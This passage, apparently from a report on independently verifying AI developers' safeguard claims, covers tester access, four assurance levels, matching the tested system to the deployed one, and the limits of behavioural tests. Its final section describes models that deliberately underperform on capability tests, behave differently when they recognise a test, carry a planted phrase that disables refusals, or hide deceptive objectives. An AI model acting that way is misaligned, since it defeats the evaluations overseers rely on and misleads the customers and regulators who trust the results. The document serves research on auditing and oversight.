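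Outside testers often had little time with a model. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. A safeguard test also needs time for attackers to adapt. In five eight-hour days, each member of a red team could spend 40 hours on the model, well short of the 100 hours in Developer B's claim.

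Brundage and colleagues report that developers often declined to promise not to train on the test questions. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, would at least reveal the terms testers work under. It asks them to disclose who they are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on publication.

There is no general public rule on which accounts are exempt from bans. The UK institute's accounts were exempt when it ran its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, but independent researchers may lose theirs. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions.

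Safeguard claims that rely on bans are hard to test when testers' accounts are protected from suspension. Brundage and colleagues note that testers need unrestricted access to examine a system's robustness, but that giving them special treatment would undermine a test of account-level controls. One remedy is Clymer and colleagues' time penalty for accounts that would have been banned. Another is a second test in which testers use ordinary accounts that the monitoring team can't recognise. The developer records how long each banned account lasted, then restores it.

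Brundage and colleagues say that most outside work measures how models behave instead of confirming specific claims, partly because companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader needs to know how much of an auditor's conclusion rests on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit.

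| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Basic safeguard failures and glaring gaps in documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, full safety cases and staff interviews | The parts examined are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Careless work, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice |
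| AAL-3 | Years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards |

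At AAL-1, an auditor could repeat Developer B's test but would have to trust Developer B's claim that customers get the same classifiers. The test alone could use up much of the budget, since 59 testers working 100 hours each at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $295,000. An AAL-2 auditor would also check whether Developer B ran its original test as described and whether the tested system was the one in use. The auditor could still miss a weaker version sold to one large customer, which an AAL-3 auditor would probably find.

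In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The top two levels are difficult because the auditor must show that nothing important is missing. An employee can disable a safety feature in moments or carry the model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, so an auditor would have to watch continuously. The records needed for this also contain the company's most valuable secrets. Cryptography might let a company prove facts about its system without revealing the system itself, but current methods need too much computing power for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small models not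 in commercial use.

An insurer may not need the top levels for a claim about a public chatbot, because anyone with an account may notice if the developer secretly weakens it. A training run, by contrast, can be hidden from everyone outside. AAL-3 would add more for claims about offline monitoring or versions for vetted users, which outsiders can't easily sample.

### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

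A test result applies to customers only if they get the system that the auditor tested. Even if the weights stay the same, a developer can change the filters, the standing instructions or the rules for routing requests to different models. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated a model halfway through a test or, when servers were busy, given testers a weaker version without notice.

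Signed records address part of this problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that a model's supplier calculate a digest of the model file, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the file, and sign a statement that ties its claims to that digest. A company that downloads the file recalculates the digest, and if the two match, the claims refer to that exact file. An automatic gate can quarantine or block the file if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they acknowledge that a matching digest can't rule out harmful behaviour hidden in the model.

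Users of a hosted model never receive its weights. The developer could sign one digest covering the weights, classifiers, thresholds and instructions, and attach it to every answer. But the signature would prove only that the developer made the statement, because the developer's servers could be running something else. To rule this out, an auditor would need access to the servers or hardware that reports which software it is running, a check that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4.

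Testers can also compare the two systems from outside. The stampr-AI project looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether such methods can detect changes to classifiers or standing instructions. This is a serious gap because classifiers may change every night.

A more direct method is to send the same requests to the tested and live systems and compare the answers. A random sample of 300 requests would probably catch a change that affects 1% of them but miss one that affects 0.01%. The tester also has to repeat requests, since a model may give different answers by chance.

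Even a good match on the day of the audit may not last. Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest, reviews after events such as a new release, and a thorough assessment of company governance once or twice a year. A certificate would lose its status after a material change, but there is no agreement on what counts as material. Developer B could set its own rule in advance, such as running a secret set of test requests after every nightly update and suspending its claim whenever the share blocked fell below a stated level.

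### Whether a detailed claim helps attackers

Developers can object that a claim detailed enough to check would also guide attackers, and for some details that risk is real. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked bypass methods, classifier weaknesses or collections of adversarial prompts could help people defeat the safeguards. The RUSI matrix rates evaluation results as medium for jailbreak risk, because they reveal known weaknesses, and high for accidental exposure.

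One response is to write two versions of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company would publish a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a partial precedent when it read an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers of the summary still have to trust the auditor, and the full version becomes a target for theft.

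Another reply is that most of the claim doesn't describe the safeguards. A developer can publish the attacker it aims to stop (such as a novice with 100 hours and $30,000), the success criterion, the version and the highest chance of success without revealing a classifier's threshold or what an attacker would need to type.

Deciding how much to publish is harder for the covered pathways and access modes. A list of ten pathogens might give attackers ideas, which is a good reason to publish only the general category and give the list to auditors. If the claim excludes fine-tuning, the developer should disclose that, preferably after fixing the weakness. Disclosure might send attackers to the fine-tuning service, but they can find the weakness by trying the service, while a business customer who doesn't know about it may rely on protection that isn't there.

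Keeping a safeguard's design secret has some value, as Nasr and colleagues found when they hid a defence's design from an automated attacker. But this is not a reason to keep secret which attacker the safeguard is meant to stop.

### What behavioural tests cannot establish

A more fundamental objection is that some claims can't be verified however many questions a tester is allowed to ask. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs can't establish that it has no hidden objectives or tendency to deceive. A model that hides such a property during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and concluded that several call for evidence that independent testers can't obtain. They had checked only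 four of the 21 against the primary text, so that finding is less secure than the logical argument.

The argument doesn't apply to Developer B's claim, which is only that certain people will rarely get certain answers. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as robustness under specified conditions. Even if the model had a hidden objective of helping those people, the claim would still be true if the classifiers blocked its answers. The argument also doesn't protect a developer from refutation, since one working jailbreak shows that a jailbreak exists, whatever is happening inside the model.

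It does reach some assumptions on which a safeguard claim may rest:

- **The model lacks a dangerous ability.** A developer may leave a pathway unguarded because the model failed the relevant tests, but the model could have deliberately underperformed.
- **The model behaves in tests as it does in use.** A model that recognised a test might refuse a request that it would accept from a customer. Clymer and colleagues' safety case makes this assumption too.
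- **No secret phrase switches off the refusals.** If somebody planted such a phrase during training, testers would be very unlikely to guess it.

Developers can depend less on these assumptions by relying more on classifiers separate from the model. A phrase that switches off the model's refusals might not get past an output classifier. A tester could check the classifiers alone by feeding them harmful answers from an unguarded model and counting how many they block.

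Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In their pilot, a developer might claim that its model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. An independent tester would check whether the model's activations predict the refusals, whether disabling particular components weakens them, and whether the mechanism appeared during safety training. The method has some support from a study they cite, in which simple classifiers trained on activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

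That study depended on access that independent testers rarely have. The secure hardware that would protect a company's weights during such a test can't yet run the largest models efficiently. Internal evidence can also mislead, because a pattern in the activations may predict refusals without causing them. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, so they require three kinds of evidence to agree. If testers still can't reproduce the results reliably, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weaker proof.
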